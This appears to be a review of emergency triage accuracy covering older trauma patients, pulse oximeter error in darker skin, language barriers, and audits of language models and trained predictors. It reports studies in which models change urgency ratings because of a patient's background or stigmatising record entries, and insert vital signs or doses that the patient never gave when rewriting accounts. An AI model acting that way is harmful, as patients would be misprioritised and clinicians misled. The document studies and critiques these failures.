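The simplest correction is a higher blood pressure cut-off for older people. Brown and colleagues tested this on the records of 1,555,944 injured people in a US data bank, replacing 90 mmHg with 110 in the criteria for vital signs and visible injuries. Among older patients, undertriage fell by 4.4 percentage points and overtriage rose by 4.3. The first figure is a share of the patients who needed a trauma centre, and the second is a share of those who didn't. If one patient in ten needs the centre, the change sends about nine more people there unnecessarily for each additional patient it correctly sends.

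The gain was also small compared with the problem. The revised criteria identified 44% of the older patients in need, up from 40%, according to *Evaluation of elderly specific pre-hospital trauma triage criteria* (Boulton, Peel and colleagues, 2021). The benefit was not limited to older patients. *Criteria for trauma team activation and staffing requirements* (Kühne, Weise and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same change reduced undertriage among younger adults by 4.3 points and raised overtriage by 5.3 points.

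An even higher cut-off may not solve this. Sulej-Niemiec, Żurowska-Wolak and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the qualification of geriatric patients to the trauma center*, looked for the best blood pressure cut-off among 6,541 injured people over 65 at a Polish hospital. The best was 129 mmHg, a normal pressure. It identified only 57% of the 94 patients who needed a trauma centre and flagged 16% of the rest. Blood pressure should have done well here, because the reference standard was a survival estimate calculated partly from blood pressure.

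Ohio changed several criteria at once. To prepare for this, Werman, Erskine and colleagues (2011), in *Development of statewide geriatric patients trauma triage criteria*, searched the state's trauma registry for cut-offs at which an older patient's risk of death was at least as high as at the existing adult cut-offs. This method sets the risk first and lets the reading vary with age. In 2009 the state adopted criteria for people aged 70 or over:

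- a systolic pressure below 100 mmHg, instead of 90
- a Glasgow score of 14 or less with a known or suspected brain injury, instead of 13
- one broken thigh or upper-arm bone after a vehicle crash, instead of two
- injuries to two or more regions of the body
- being hit by a vehicle as a pedestrian
- a fall from any height, even from standing, with signs of brain injury such as confusion or vomiting.

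*Optimising prehospital trauma triage for older adults* (Harthi, Goodacre and Sampson, 2025) summarises a test of these criteria on registry records. The criteria identified 93% of severely injured older patients, compared with 61% for the adult criteria. Specificity, the share of patients without severe injuries who were correctly excluded, fell from 61% to 49%.

The table compares this with other changes that Boulton and colleagues reviewed. The last column is a calculation that assumes 5% of older ambulance patients have a severe injury, as in one of the reviewed studies.

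| Change to the criteria for older patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Extra false alarms per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 110 instead of 90 mmHg | 40% to 44% | 75% to 71% | 19 |
| Ohio's criteria instead of its adult criteria | 61% to 93% | 61% to 49% | 7 |
| Stricter cut-offs for all vital signs | 39.9% to 74.4% | 89.9% to 47.5% | 23 |
| The same, plus any patient with two or more other illnesses | 74.4% to 91.3% | 47.5% to 16.9% | 34 |

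Ohio's criteria appear to offer the best trade-off, but they could raise more false alarms in an ordinary ambulance service, because their results come from a trauma registry, which leaves out many people with minor injuries. In the last row, adding a risk factor that most older people have makes the criteria flag 83% of the patients without a severe injury.

*Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* (Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner, 2026) examined 2,508 patients at a hospital in Bergen, 384 of them severely injured. The criteria missed 44 of the 384 (11.5%). Of those 44, 33 had a listed risk factor, such as being over 60 or taking a blood thinner, but under Norway's plan these factors can't trigger a trauma team by themselves. If they could, the criteria would have missed 2.9% of the severely injured patients and caused 223 more false alarms, or about seven for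 each additional case found.

That estimate is probably too favourable. The registry included people with minor injuries only if a trauma team had met them, so it left out most older people who fell but weren't badly hurt. Harthi and colleagues cite research in which making age over 55 a mandatory criterion sent 60 to 65 people with less severe injuries to a trauma centre for each additional severe injury found.

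A 2023 German guideline introduced four criteria that closely resemble Ohio's, and Koch's data show how much they might have helped. The blood pressure criterion, below 100 mmHg, applied to 21 patients who needed a trauma team but did not get one. The criteria for head injury, multiple injuries and broken bones applied to 20, 14 and 2 such patients. Together, the four criteria applied to at most 57 of the 155 missed cases. Incomplete records may explain part of the shortfall, since crews recorded a blood pressure for only 862 of the 1,371 older patients.

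### From the registry to the ambulance

All these figures hold only if crews follow the criteria. Caterino, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Geriatric‐Specific Trauma Triage Criteria on Outcomes in Injured Older Adults*, compared the three years before Ohio introduced the criteria with the three years after, using records of 34,499 people aged 70 or over. The share who qualified for a trauma centre rose from 44% to 58%, but the share whom ambulances took to one rose only from 44% to 45%.

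Deaths in hospital fell from 7.1% to 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment, patients with mild injuries had 19% lower odds of dying and slightly more patients went home, but survival did not improve among the severely injured, whom the criteria were meant to help. Since ambulances took hardly any more patients to trauma centres, other changes in care are a more likely explanation for the improvements. Because crews mostly did not follow the criteria, the study doesn't show that the criteria fail to save lives when followed.

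Low compliance also occurs outside Ohio. Alshibani and colleagues describe a US study in which only 222 (38%) of the 583 older patients who met the existing criteria went to a higher-level trauma centre. Distance and the wishes of the patient or family can be reasons. Crews may also not believe that someone who tripped on a carpet is badly hurt.

New criteria changed practice in Ontario, at least for a while. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured adults between 2009 and 2020. The update raised the general blood pressure cut-off and directed crews to choose a trauma centre more readily for patients over 65 with a pressure below 110. When it took full effect, the undertriage rate fell by 15.2% in relative terms. The rate was very high over the whole period, with 63.5% of severely injured patients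 first going to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre.

Undertriage then rose by 2.4% a year, which would cancel the gain in about seven years. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that crews returned to old habits as time passed after their training, but they had no ambulance notes to check this. They recommend regular feedback. Ontario changed many criteria at once, so the study also can't isolate the effect of the age-specific one.

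The US guideline now goes further than Ontario's did. In its 2011 version, a blood pressure below 110 in someone over 65 was only a factor for crews to consider. The 2021 revision, which Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022) set out in *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*, made it a criterion on its own. The revision still lists low falls among the risk factors that crews should weigh. Recent evaluations provide little evidence on whether it works, because Tillmann's data end in March 2020 and Buljo's cover 2017 to 2021, under Norwegian criteria that kept the cut-off at 90 for all ages.

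It is also uncertain how much a trauma team would help the patients whom hospitals now miss. In 2023, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*, 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients weren't met by a trauma team, and 38 of the 254 died. All but two of those who died were over 64, and all but one had fallen from a low height. Buljo and colleagues note that many older people with an isolated head injury are poor candidates for surgery, and suggest a separate route to a geriatric trauma team. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, a small study at 12 German centres, did not find lower 48-hour survival among undertriaged patients. But all the patients in that study reached a leading trauma centre, so the result may not apply to people who go to a small local hospital.

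The injury score used in most of these studies can also underrate older patients. In Bergen, 30 patients over 60 died within 30 days, and 10 of them had a score too low to count as severely injured. Every younger adult who died had a high score. The usual method would have classed those ten older patients as correctly triaged even if nobody had called a team for them.

### When the oximeter reads too high

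A blood pressure reading may be accurate but judged against the wrong cut-off for the patient, whereas an oxygen reading may itself be wrong. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two kinds of light in a different proportion from oxygen-poor blood, and the device converts that proportion into a percentage using measurements from volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and readings are more often too high in people with darker skin.

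*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, which measure oxygen directly. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

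A small oximeter error can change a triage decision. Suppose a woman with pneumonia has a true oxygen saturation of 88%, but the oximeter shows 92%. That reading is just too high to trigger the Emergency Severity Index's check for values below 92%. If she had been injured, it also would not meet the US trauma criterion of below 90%.

A trained model has no cut-off for oxygen alone, but it makes the same mistake. Suppose it estimates a 2% risk of a critical event for a patient like her with a saturation of 96%, and each percentage point below 96% multiplies the odds by 1.25. It would estimate her risk at 10.8% from the true saturation of 88%, but it estimates 4.7% from the displayed 92%. If the hospital treats anyone above 5% as urgent, the wrong reading means she has to wait. Neither a person looking at the record nor a detector for unfamiliar cases would find a fault, because 92% is a common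 value and the model has calculated correctly from it.

Oximeter error does less harm when other abnormal signs would still flag the patient. In Bergen, 15 severely injured patients had an oxygen saturation below 90%, and 13 of them also met another criterion for vital signs or visible injuries. The error probably matters more in pneumonia and other lung disease, where low oxygen may be the clearest warning.

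The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical oximeters before companies can sell them. In 2013 it recommended that manufacturers test them on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports an analysis of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A summary may omit a test that the company did carry out, but a hospital choosing an oximeter still can't find the result.

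In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, calling for more study participants and two measures of skin tone, one by eye against a colour chart and one by instrument. It also wants a prominent label on newly reviewed devices that have performed comparably across skin tones. The document was still a draft in April 2026, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. It doesn't cover general wellness products, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, though a person at home may well type a reading from one into a symptom checker.

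### What a trained model can correct

Applying a better formula to the same vital signs seems to improve triage little. Boulton and colleagues include two attempts for people aged 65 or over. A regression equation for those who had fallen on level ground found 96.5% of severe injuries, with a specificity of 37.1%. Criteria from a decision tree, a method that learns a sequence of cut-offs from past cases, found 92.1%, with a specificity of 41.5%. Ohio's manually written list did about as well as either, at 93% and 49%. The three used different patients, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the measurements limit accuracy more than the formula does.

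New information about the patient could do more. Suppose 1,000 older people have a systolic blood pressure between 110 and 119 after a fall. For 900 of them, this is close to normal, and 2% are bleeding. The other 100 usually have a pressure of about 155, and 15% of them are bleeding. A model given only today's reading estimates everyone's risk at 3.3%, so with a threshold of 5% it misses all 33 people who are bleeding. If it is also given each person's usual pressure, it flags the 100, including 15 of the 33 who are bleeding. A list of current drugs could also help, because a heart rate of 75 is less reassuring in someone on a beta-blocker.

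None of the eight sets of criteria in Boulton's review includes the patient's usual blood pressure or frailty. An ambulance crew may have no access to either. A hospital model could take past readings from the record, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor would have none, so the model would have to use the average for that age.

In this example, 18 bleeding people still have a pressure that is normal for them. Adjusting for age or drugs will not find them, so they need another test, much as an early ECG finds some heart attacks without chest pain. For older trauma patients, *The 2023 WSES guidelines on the management of trauma* (De Simone, Chouillard and colleagues, 2024) recommend an early blood test for acid or lactate and a low threshold for a CT scan. Acid and lactate both build up when tissues get too little blood. Repeated readings can also reveal a falling pressure, but this takes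 time.

Oximeter error is harder to correct with software. If a model had each patient's skin tone and enough arterial blood tests to learn from, it could estimate how far readings run high on average. But if the average error in a group were two points, subtracting two would turn the woman's 92% into 90%, still above her true 88%, and would make the reading too low for anyone in the group whose oximeter was accurate. Most hospital records don't include skin tone, though they may include race, and the error can also differ between devices. An arterial blood test is the more reliable check for a patient who looks more breathless than the reading suggests.

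## How the patient's words, language and record change the urgency assigned

Two patients with the same illness and vital signs can get different urgency ratings because one of them speaks no English or has a record that mentions heroin. A nurse may misunderstand such a patient, ask fewer questions or discount the answers. A language model usually has only the text, so it depends even more than a nurse does on how someone has described the case.

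### Children, and families who speak another language

Young children often can't describe their symptoms, and hospitals seem to triage some groups of children less accurately than others. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kaiser Permanente study of more than a million children's visits to 21 emergency departments. Nurses undertriaged 7% of the visits and overtriaged 59%, and undertriage was more likely for Black and Hispanic children than for White children. Because the 7% is a share of all visits, it doesn't measure how often nurses missed urgent cases.

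Hoffmann and colleagues studied 78,411 visits by patients aged 5 to 17 with mental or behavioural symptoms at 15 US emergency departments between 2021 and 2023. They used definitions based on the ESI handbook to check whether the ESI level assigned by the nurse fitted the child's electronic record. The data they took from the record were the child's first vital signs, alertness and pain score, any emergency drugs, the kinds of resource used, and whether the child went home. For example, a child rated III counted as undertriaged if a vital sign was in the danger range, if pain was at least 7 out of 10, or if the child needed an emergency drug.

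By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 8.5% of the visits with complete enough records. The rate was 8.3% for families who preferred English, 10.4% for those who preferred Spanish and 12.7% for those with another preferred language. After adjustment for hospital, age, time of arrival and other characteristics, Spanish-speaking families had 1.31 times the odds of undertriage.

The ethnic difference appeared only after adjustment. The unadjusted rates were 8.1% for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for White children, but the adjusted odds were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children and 1.28 times as high for Black children as for White children. This pattern could arise if the groups tend to go to different hospitals. Suppose one hospital undertriages 5% of White children and 7% of Hispanic children, and another undertriages 10% and 14%. If 30% of the White children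 and 80% of the Hispanic children go to the first hospital, the combined rates are 8.5% and 8.4%, even though Hispanic children are undertriaged more often at both hospitals. Hoffmann and colleagues don't report which of their adjustments revealed the gap.

Their odds also compare undertriaged visits only with correctly triaged ones, which can mislead. The odds of undertriage were almost twice as high for children aged 5 to 9 as for those aged 10 to 14, yet nurses undertriaged a smaller share of the younger group's visits (6.5% compared with 8.6%). Nurses overtriaged 81% of the younger group's visits, which left few correct ratings for the comparison. Black children had higher adjusted odds of both undertriage and overtriage than White children, so their ratings may simply have been less accurate.

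### What the hospital records can't explain

These records can't show why Spanish-speaking families fared worse. The nurse may have given the same facts a lower rating, or may have learned fewer facts because nobody interpreted. The families may also have come with different complaints, which the analysis did not adjust for.

Later care may also contribute to the difference, because whether the nurse's rating counts as wrong depends partly on the treatment the child received afterwards. The list of emergency drugs included injections that staff use to restrain agitated patients. If staff sedate children from one group more readily, more of those children will count as undertriaged even if the nurse rated them fairly.

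The definitions also leave out the main danger in many of these visits, which is that the child will harm themselves or others. The ESI handbook recommends level II for a child at this risk, but the database did not record the risk. A suicidal child whom a nurse wrongly rated III would count as correctly triaged, or even overtriaged, if the vital signs were normal and the child needed no emergency drug. The study may therefore undercount dangerous misses, and much of the 57% overtriage may have been justified.

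Researchers could narrow down the cause by applying the ESI rules automatically to only what the nurse recorded at triage, then comparing the result with the nurse's rating. If nurses rated Spanish-speaking children as less urgent than the rules did, and did so more often than for English-speaking children, the difference would probably lie in the nurses' judgement or in something they saw but did not record. If the automated ratings were also not urgent enough for Spanish-speaking children who later proved seriously ill, the notes probably lacked information. This comparison would not prove bias, because a nurse can have good reasons to depart from the rules.

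Hoffmann and colleagues recommend using professional interpreters more in triage and cite research showing that emergency staff routinely underuse them. But their analysis did not include whether an interpreter was present, so it can't show how much undertriage interpreters would prevent. The case for interpreters rests mainly on the plausible argument that nurses can't take a symptom into account if nobody has translated the patient's description of it.

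An interpreter may also help staff notice new confusion, which by itself justifies level II. If the nurse and the patient don't share a language, the nurse may not realise that the patient's answers make no sense. A relative who knows how the patient normally speaks and behaves can help too, even when the patient speaks English.

Another option for behavioural visits is a more detailed scale, such as the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale, which describes the behaviour and symptoms that belong to each of five levels. One US children's emergency department introduced it together with changes to staffing and rooms, and afterwards had fewer staff injuries and shorter visits. The other changes may explain the improvement, and Hoffmann and colleagues did not report undertriage figures.

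### The same case with one detail changed

Researchers can't send the same child through triage twice, once with English-speaking parents and once with Spanish-speaking ones. They can do the equivalent with software. A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the patient's race, while every clinical fact stays the same. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the system gives the two versions different urgency levels:

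flip rate = pairs with different ratings ÷ all pairs

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five language models on versions of 120 real emergency cases that differed in the patient's stated race. Changing White to Black changed between 6.2% and 10.6% of the urgency ratings, depending on the model. The published counts total 574 changes, of which 462 (80%) were to a more urgent rating. Many of the changes may be noise, because the models' answers included some randomness, but randomness should raise and lower ratings about equally often and would not produce such a large imbalance.

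When several copies of a model discussed a case and agreed on a rating, the average gap between Black and White versions was small, never more than 0.07 of an ESI level. But a small average can hide large effects on individual patients. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its rating in 41% of comparisons. Half of the changes were upward and half downward, so the average shift was almost zero.

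Aljohani and colleagues had each model rate 352 records from a children's emergency department, before and after adding one phrase about the patient's background or the circumstances of the visit. They instructed the models to ignore such details unless they directly changed the clinical urgency. They also repeated identical inputs to check each model's consistency, and excluded one model that rarely gave the same answer. The table covers the original version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version the team trained further on triage cases.

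| Phrase added to the record | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Retrained: less urgent | Retrained: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% | 6.8% | 0.9% |
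| Psychiatric diagnosis and admission | 1.7% | 14.2% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Active substance-use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% | 2.6% | 5.1% |

Adding a statement that the patient speaks English changed 19% of the original model's ratings, although speaking English has no bearing on how ill a patient is. An audit that only compares records with and without a label can therefore mistake the effect of adding any text for prejudice against a group. It is fairer to compare two labels of the same kind. When compared this way, the original model favoured patients who needed an interpreter over those who spoke English, and homeless patients over those with stable housing. It more often gave lower urgency ratings to patients with an active substance-use disorder than to patients with no substance use.

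### Whether fairness instructions and retraining help

Background details still influenced the models despite the instruction to ignore them. Wang and colleagues found something similar with teams of models. Instructing the final model to be fair, or removing demographic words from its input, left the racial gap unchanged because the earlier models' ratings already contained it.

The racial gap did shrink when the models in a team received versions of the case with different demographic labels and discussed their ratings. The reduction was 67 to 94% in the arrangements where every version influenced each round. A hospital could also remove the patient's race before any model reads the case. That would eliminate the label's effect, but other details, such as language or neighbourhood, could still suggest the patient's race.

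Retraining reduced the overall flip rate in Aljohani's audit from 16.0% to 5.3%. A model could also achieve a low rate by ignoring everything, so the audit tested added details that should raise the urgency. The retrained model raised every rating when active seizures were added and 89% of ratings when new confusion was added, compared with 78% for the original model. Some of the remaining patients may already have been at a suitable level. The retrained model still lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when the record mentioned a busy overnight or weekend shift, although how busy the department is has no bearing on how ill a child is.

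Aljohani and colleagues also report stable results on 245 cases modelled on the ESI handbook, which they describe as an external test. But the retrained model's training data also included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, the test is weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

A low flip rate also doesn't show that the ratings are right. If a child with sepsis needs level II and the model assigns level III whatever language the family speaks, the flip rate is zero and the model has missed the case in both versions. To find such misses, evaluators need to know how ill the patient was.

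### A stigmatising entry and a patient who later deteriorated

UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues in Dallas tested three language models on emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and had the models choose which should have priority. With only clinical information, the models did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated. The team then added details to the records and checked whether the models' choices changed.

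*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the choice against that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%, though results varied widely between models. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every model and at both hospitals, while race, language and insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

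Stigmatising phrases did more harm than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Wording alone doesn't explain this gap, because some of the phrases also differ in their facts. One neutral phrase described a patient with opioid use disorder on maintenance therapy, while its stigmatising counterpart described someone who had injected heroin that day. That difference is clinically relevant because recent injection raises the risk of overdose and serious infection, which, if anything, should have moved the patient up the queue.

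### Why some studies find the opposite

Wang's results seem to contradict the idea that models underrate marginalised patients, and they aren't unusual. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases with 32 variants each. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the models steered marginalised patients towards more urgent or more invasive care. A test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, by contrast, found no significant effect of race or gender.

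The studies' results differ partly because they changed different details about the patient. Race and homelessness describe who a patient is or how the patient lives. A record of frequent visits or psychiatric emergencies suggests a harmless explanation for today's symptoms, which may be why these details lowered a patient's priority in the UT Southwestern study.

Wang and Aljohani also had models rate one patient at a time, so a model could raise the urgency for everyone with a worrying background. The UT Southwestern models had to choose between two patients, as a nurse does when only one bed is free. This difference may help explain why a psychiatric history raised the urgency for children in Aljohani's audit but lowered patients' priority in the UT Southwestern test. When rating one patient, the model may treat the history as a sign of possible self-harm, which justifies level II. When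 the other patient has a purely physical complaint, the same history may make the symptoms look less serious. Neither study tested this explanation.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that depend on sex and race together. An audit that changes one label at a time could miss these biases.

None of this supports the claim that language models generally underrate marginalised patients. There is stronger evidence that a particular entry in the record can push a seriously ill patient down the queue, because the UT Southwestern team knew which patients had deteriorated. Assigning higher urgency to one group can also harm patients. If two patients are equally ill and a model moves one forward because of race, the other waits longer.

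### When patients describe the illness themselves

Most tests of medical language models use tidy case descriptions in a doctor's style. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell the cases in 1,000 medical exam questions in three ways. One version kept the clinical style. In another, the patient talked about money and work as well as symptoms, and in the third, about family and tradition, often with metaphors for bodily sensations. A separate check confirmed that each retelling preserved the original facts.

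All 12 models tested did worse on the patients' versions. On average, they answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical style, 54.6% in the version about money and work, and 53.1% in the version about family and tradition. Across the two patients' versions, they made an average of 26% more errors than in the clinical style, although the illnesses were the same.

In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia has no hallucinations. In the third version of the case, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Given that version, eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations. They seem to have responded to the word "phantoms" and missed the negation.

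Style may not be the only cause of the gap. The patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually contained extra details, and the model that wrote them was set to allow more variation. Singh and colleagues tested length and extra details separately, and neither explained the gap. In 84 cases, the version about money and work happened to include the whole original description as well, and accuracy was still 6.8 percentage points lower than in the clinical style. The questions asked about diagnosis, tests or treatment, so the study doesn't show how often the urgency would have been wrong. An error might change the triage level if the model missed the "not" in "the pain has not gone away", but would rarely do so if it confused two kinds of dementia.

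Dialect may have a similar effect, but the evidence is thin. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote 20 chest-illness cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. Llama 3.1, a general model, diagnosed 16 of the 20 correctly in standard English and 13 in Pidgin. N-ATLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages and accents, fell from 17 to 11. These small differences still suggest that a hospital should test a model on the way its own patients speak, even if the developer designed it for the region.

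### Rewriting the account before rating it

In Singh and colleagues' study, telling the models to disregard the patient's style closed only 14% of the gap, and part of that came from the models getting worse on the clinical versions. Adding an instruction to reason step by step raised the figure to 22%.

Splitting the task in two worked better. The model first rewrote the patient's account as a short clinical description, then answered from that description without seeing the original. Among the 11 models that could do this reliably, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points.

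Extracting the facts into a fixed form reduced the gap just as much, but it did so by lowering accuracy on both versions, and more on the clinical ones than on the patients'. Overall, the models' accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower with the form than with the rewritten description. The form preserved less than three quarters of the facts in the patients' accounts, while the rewrite preserved more than four fifths. The form had no field for exposures, for example, so even if the diver with an aching shoulder and tingling fingers had mentioned the dive, which made the case urgent, the form could have left it out.

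The models also sometimes invented facts when they rewrote patients' accounts. About a third of the rewrites gave an age in years that the patient hadn't stated, typically eight years off. Between 19% and 29% contained a vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the original. In triage, an invented normal blood pressure could outweigh a worrying symptom, and someone reading only the rewrite wouldn't know that the reading was made up.

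Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own words visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to include only values from the original. An intake system could also leave missing facts blank and ask the patient for them, and a nurse who sees that the blood pressure is blank would at least know to measure it.

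## Trained predictors: labels that repeat past misses and groups too small to count

Even with a complete and accurate record, a predictor can underrate a patient because of how its developers trained it. For each past visit, they give the model the information that was available at triage and a label, the answer the model is trained to give. A loss function turns the gap between the model's prediction and the label into a penalty, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty. The model may underrate atypical patients because their labels are wrong or because there are too few of them to affect the average much.

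### Copying nurses or predicting outcomes

The easiest label to obtain is the urgency level the nurse assigned. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* describes a Korean model, built from the records of 133,198 patients, that copies such ratings. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a language model mainly on nurses' ratings of 117,247 children's visits. They acknowledge that these ratings are an imperfect standard, but they measured only how closely the model reproduced them.

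A model that perfectly copied the California nurses' ratings would miss the same 34.1% of patients who needed critical interventions. A real model may do better or worse than the nurses. Suppose 100 similar patients all belong in level II, and nurses rate 70 of them II and 30 of them III. A model that always gives the most common rating puts all 100 in level II, which corrects the nurses' 30 errors. If nurses rate only 30 of them II, the same model puts all 100 in level III and rates every patient too low. Such a model therefore removes occasional errors but can repeat a common error for every similar patient. Nurses are most likely to share an error when the illness is atypical.

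Developers can also lose difficult cases when they choose which records to use. Aljohani and colleagues left out children so ill that staff took them straight to a room, as well as visits mainly for mental health or behaviour. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, excluded patients recorded as deceased. Their 2,083 cases included only 12 patients rated IV and none rated V, so the models had almost no chance to learn from serious cases that nurses had rated that low.

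The alternative is to train on what happened after triage. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool that uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict three outcomes: emergency surgery, death or intensive care, and hospital admission. The tool recommends level 1 or 2 when either of the first two has a high probability, and uses the probability of admission to separate the lower levels.

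Researchers usually summarise the performance of such models with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *The Use of Machine Learning in Emergency Care Units*, a systematic review, includes a study of 52,037 children's visits in which a neural network predicted critical care with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for conventional triage.

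A model trained on outcomes can learn a pattern that nurses overlook, but only if someone eventually recognised the illness. If a doctor sends home a patient with an unrecognised heart attack, that patient's label is "not urgent". *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* covers only patients who stayed for observation or hospital care, which excludes anyone sent home by mistake.

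A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future health care costs as a stand-in for need, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients had costs that were $1,801 a year lower on average than those of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software underrated their need. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Changing the selection so that Black and White patients at that cut-off were equally sick would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

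The software did not use race, so removing it from the inputs could not have fixed this. Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way but on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. In triage, hospital admission could be a similarly misleading label if doctors admit some groups less readily than equally ill patients in other groups.

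### Patients whom nobody tested

Some diagnoses appear in the record only if a doctor ordered a particular test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If developers treat a missing test result as a negative one, the model learns to predict that patients whom doctors tend not to test are healthy.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, using 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. After 2.9% of visits, doctors ordered either a stress test or catheterisation, the definitive test for a blocked heart artery, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries. They trained a model on the tested patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery, then used it to find high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. In the highest of ten risk bands, 15.6% of untested patients died or had a serious heart problem within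 30 days, compared with 1.1% of all eligible untested patients. Clinical rules recommend considering a test when this risk is above 2%.

Among the highest-risk untested patients who also had no ECG, 4.3% had one of these events. This suggests that doctors missed the danger, since they would have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, even for patients they judged too frail for treatment. Among all the highest-risk patients, the death rate over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived during the shifts with the highest testing rates than for those who arrived during the shifts with the lowest. This is stronger evidence that doctors missed treatable illness, although the patients were not randomly assigned to shifts.

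The model was often wrong about untested patients too. If its scores were right, testing the high-risk ones would find 2,738 more blockages, but doctors had found only 266 in the same part of the data. For patients who had an ECG, adding it to the model lowered the predicted risk in 97.5% of cases. Doctors had evidently used information that the model lacked, so developers can't simply fill in the missing labels with the model's predictions.

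Mullainathan and Obermeyer also tested whether doctors give too much weight to stereotypical symptoms. They used a theory in which a doctor's perceived risk is

P(blockage | symptom) × *g*[P(symptom | blockage) ÷ P(symptom | no blockage)]

The first factor is the true risk for someone with the symptom. The second, *g*, increases with the ratio of the symptom's frequency in people with a blockage to its frequency in people without one. That ratio is above one for chest pain and below one for nausea and dizziness. The theory therefore predicts that doctors will test people with chest pain more often than people with nausea, even when their true risk is the same.

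The data fit this prediction. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than those without it. The study also reports that 99.4% of high-risk patients who weren't tested were in the fifth of patients whose risk came least from stereotypical symptoms. That figure is less convincing, because the measure subtracts each patient's total risk, which tends to put high-risk patients in that fifth anyway.

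### When a model ranks untested patients backwards

Developers may try to avoid false-negative labels by training only on tested patients, but this can make the model rate healthy-looking patients as higher risk than sick-looking ones. Suppose a model uses only the ECG. Of 10,000 people with a normal ECG, 100 have a blockage that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms or blood results, but only 99 of the other 9,900. Of another 10,000 people with an abnormal ECG, 1,000 have a blockage, and doctors test half of those with a blockage and half of those without. Among tested patients, 48% of those with a normal ECG have a blockage (90 of 189), compared with 10% of those with an abnormal ECG (500 of 5,000).

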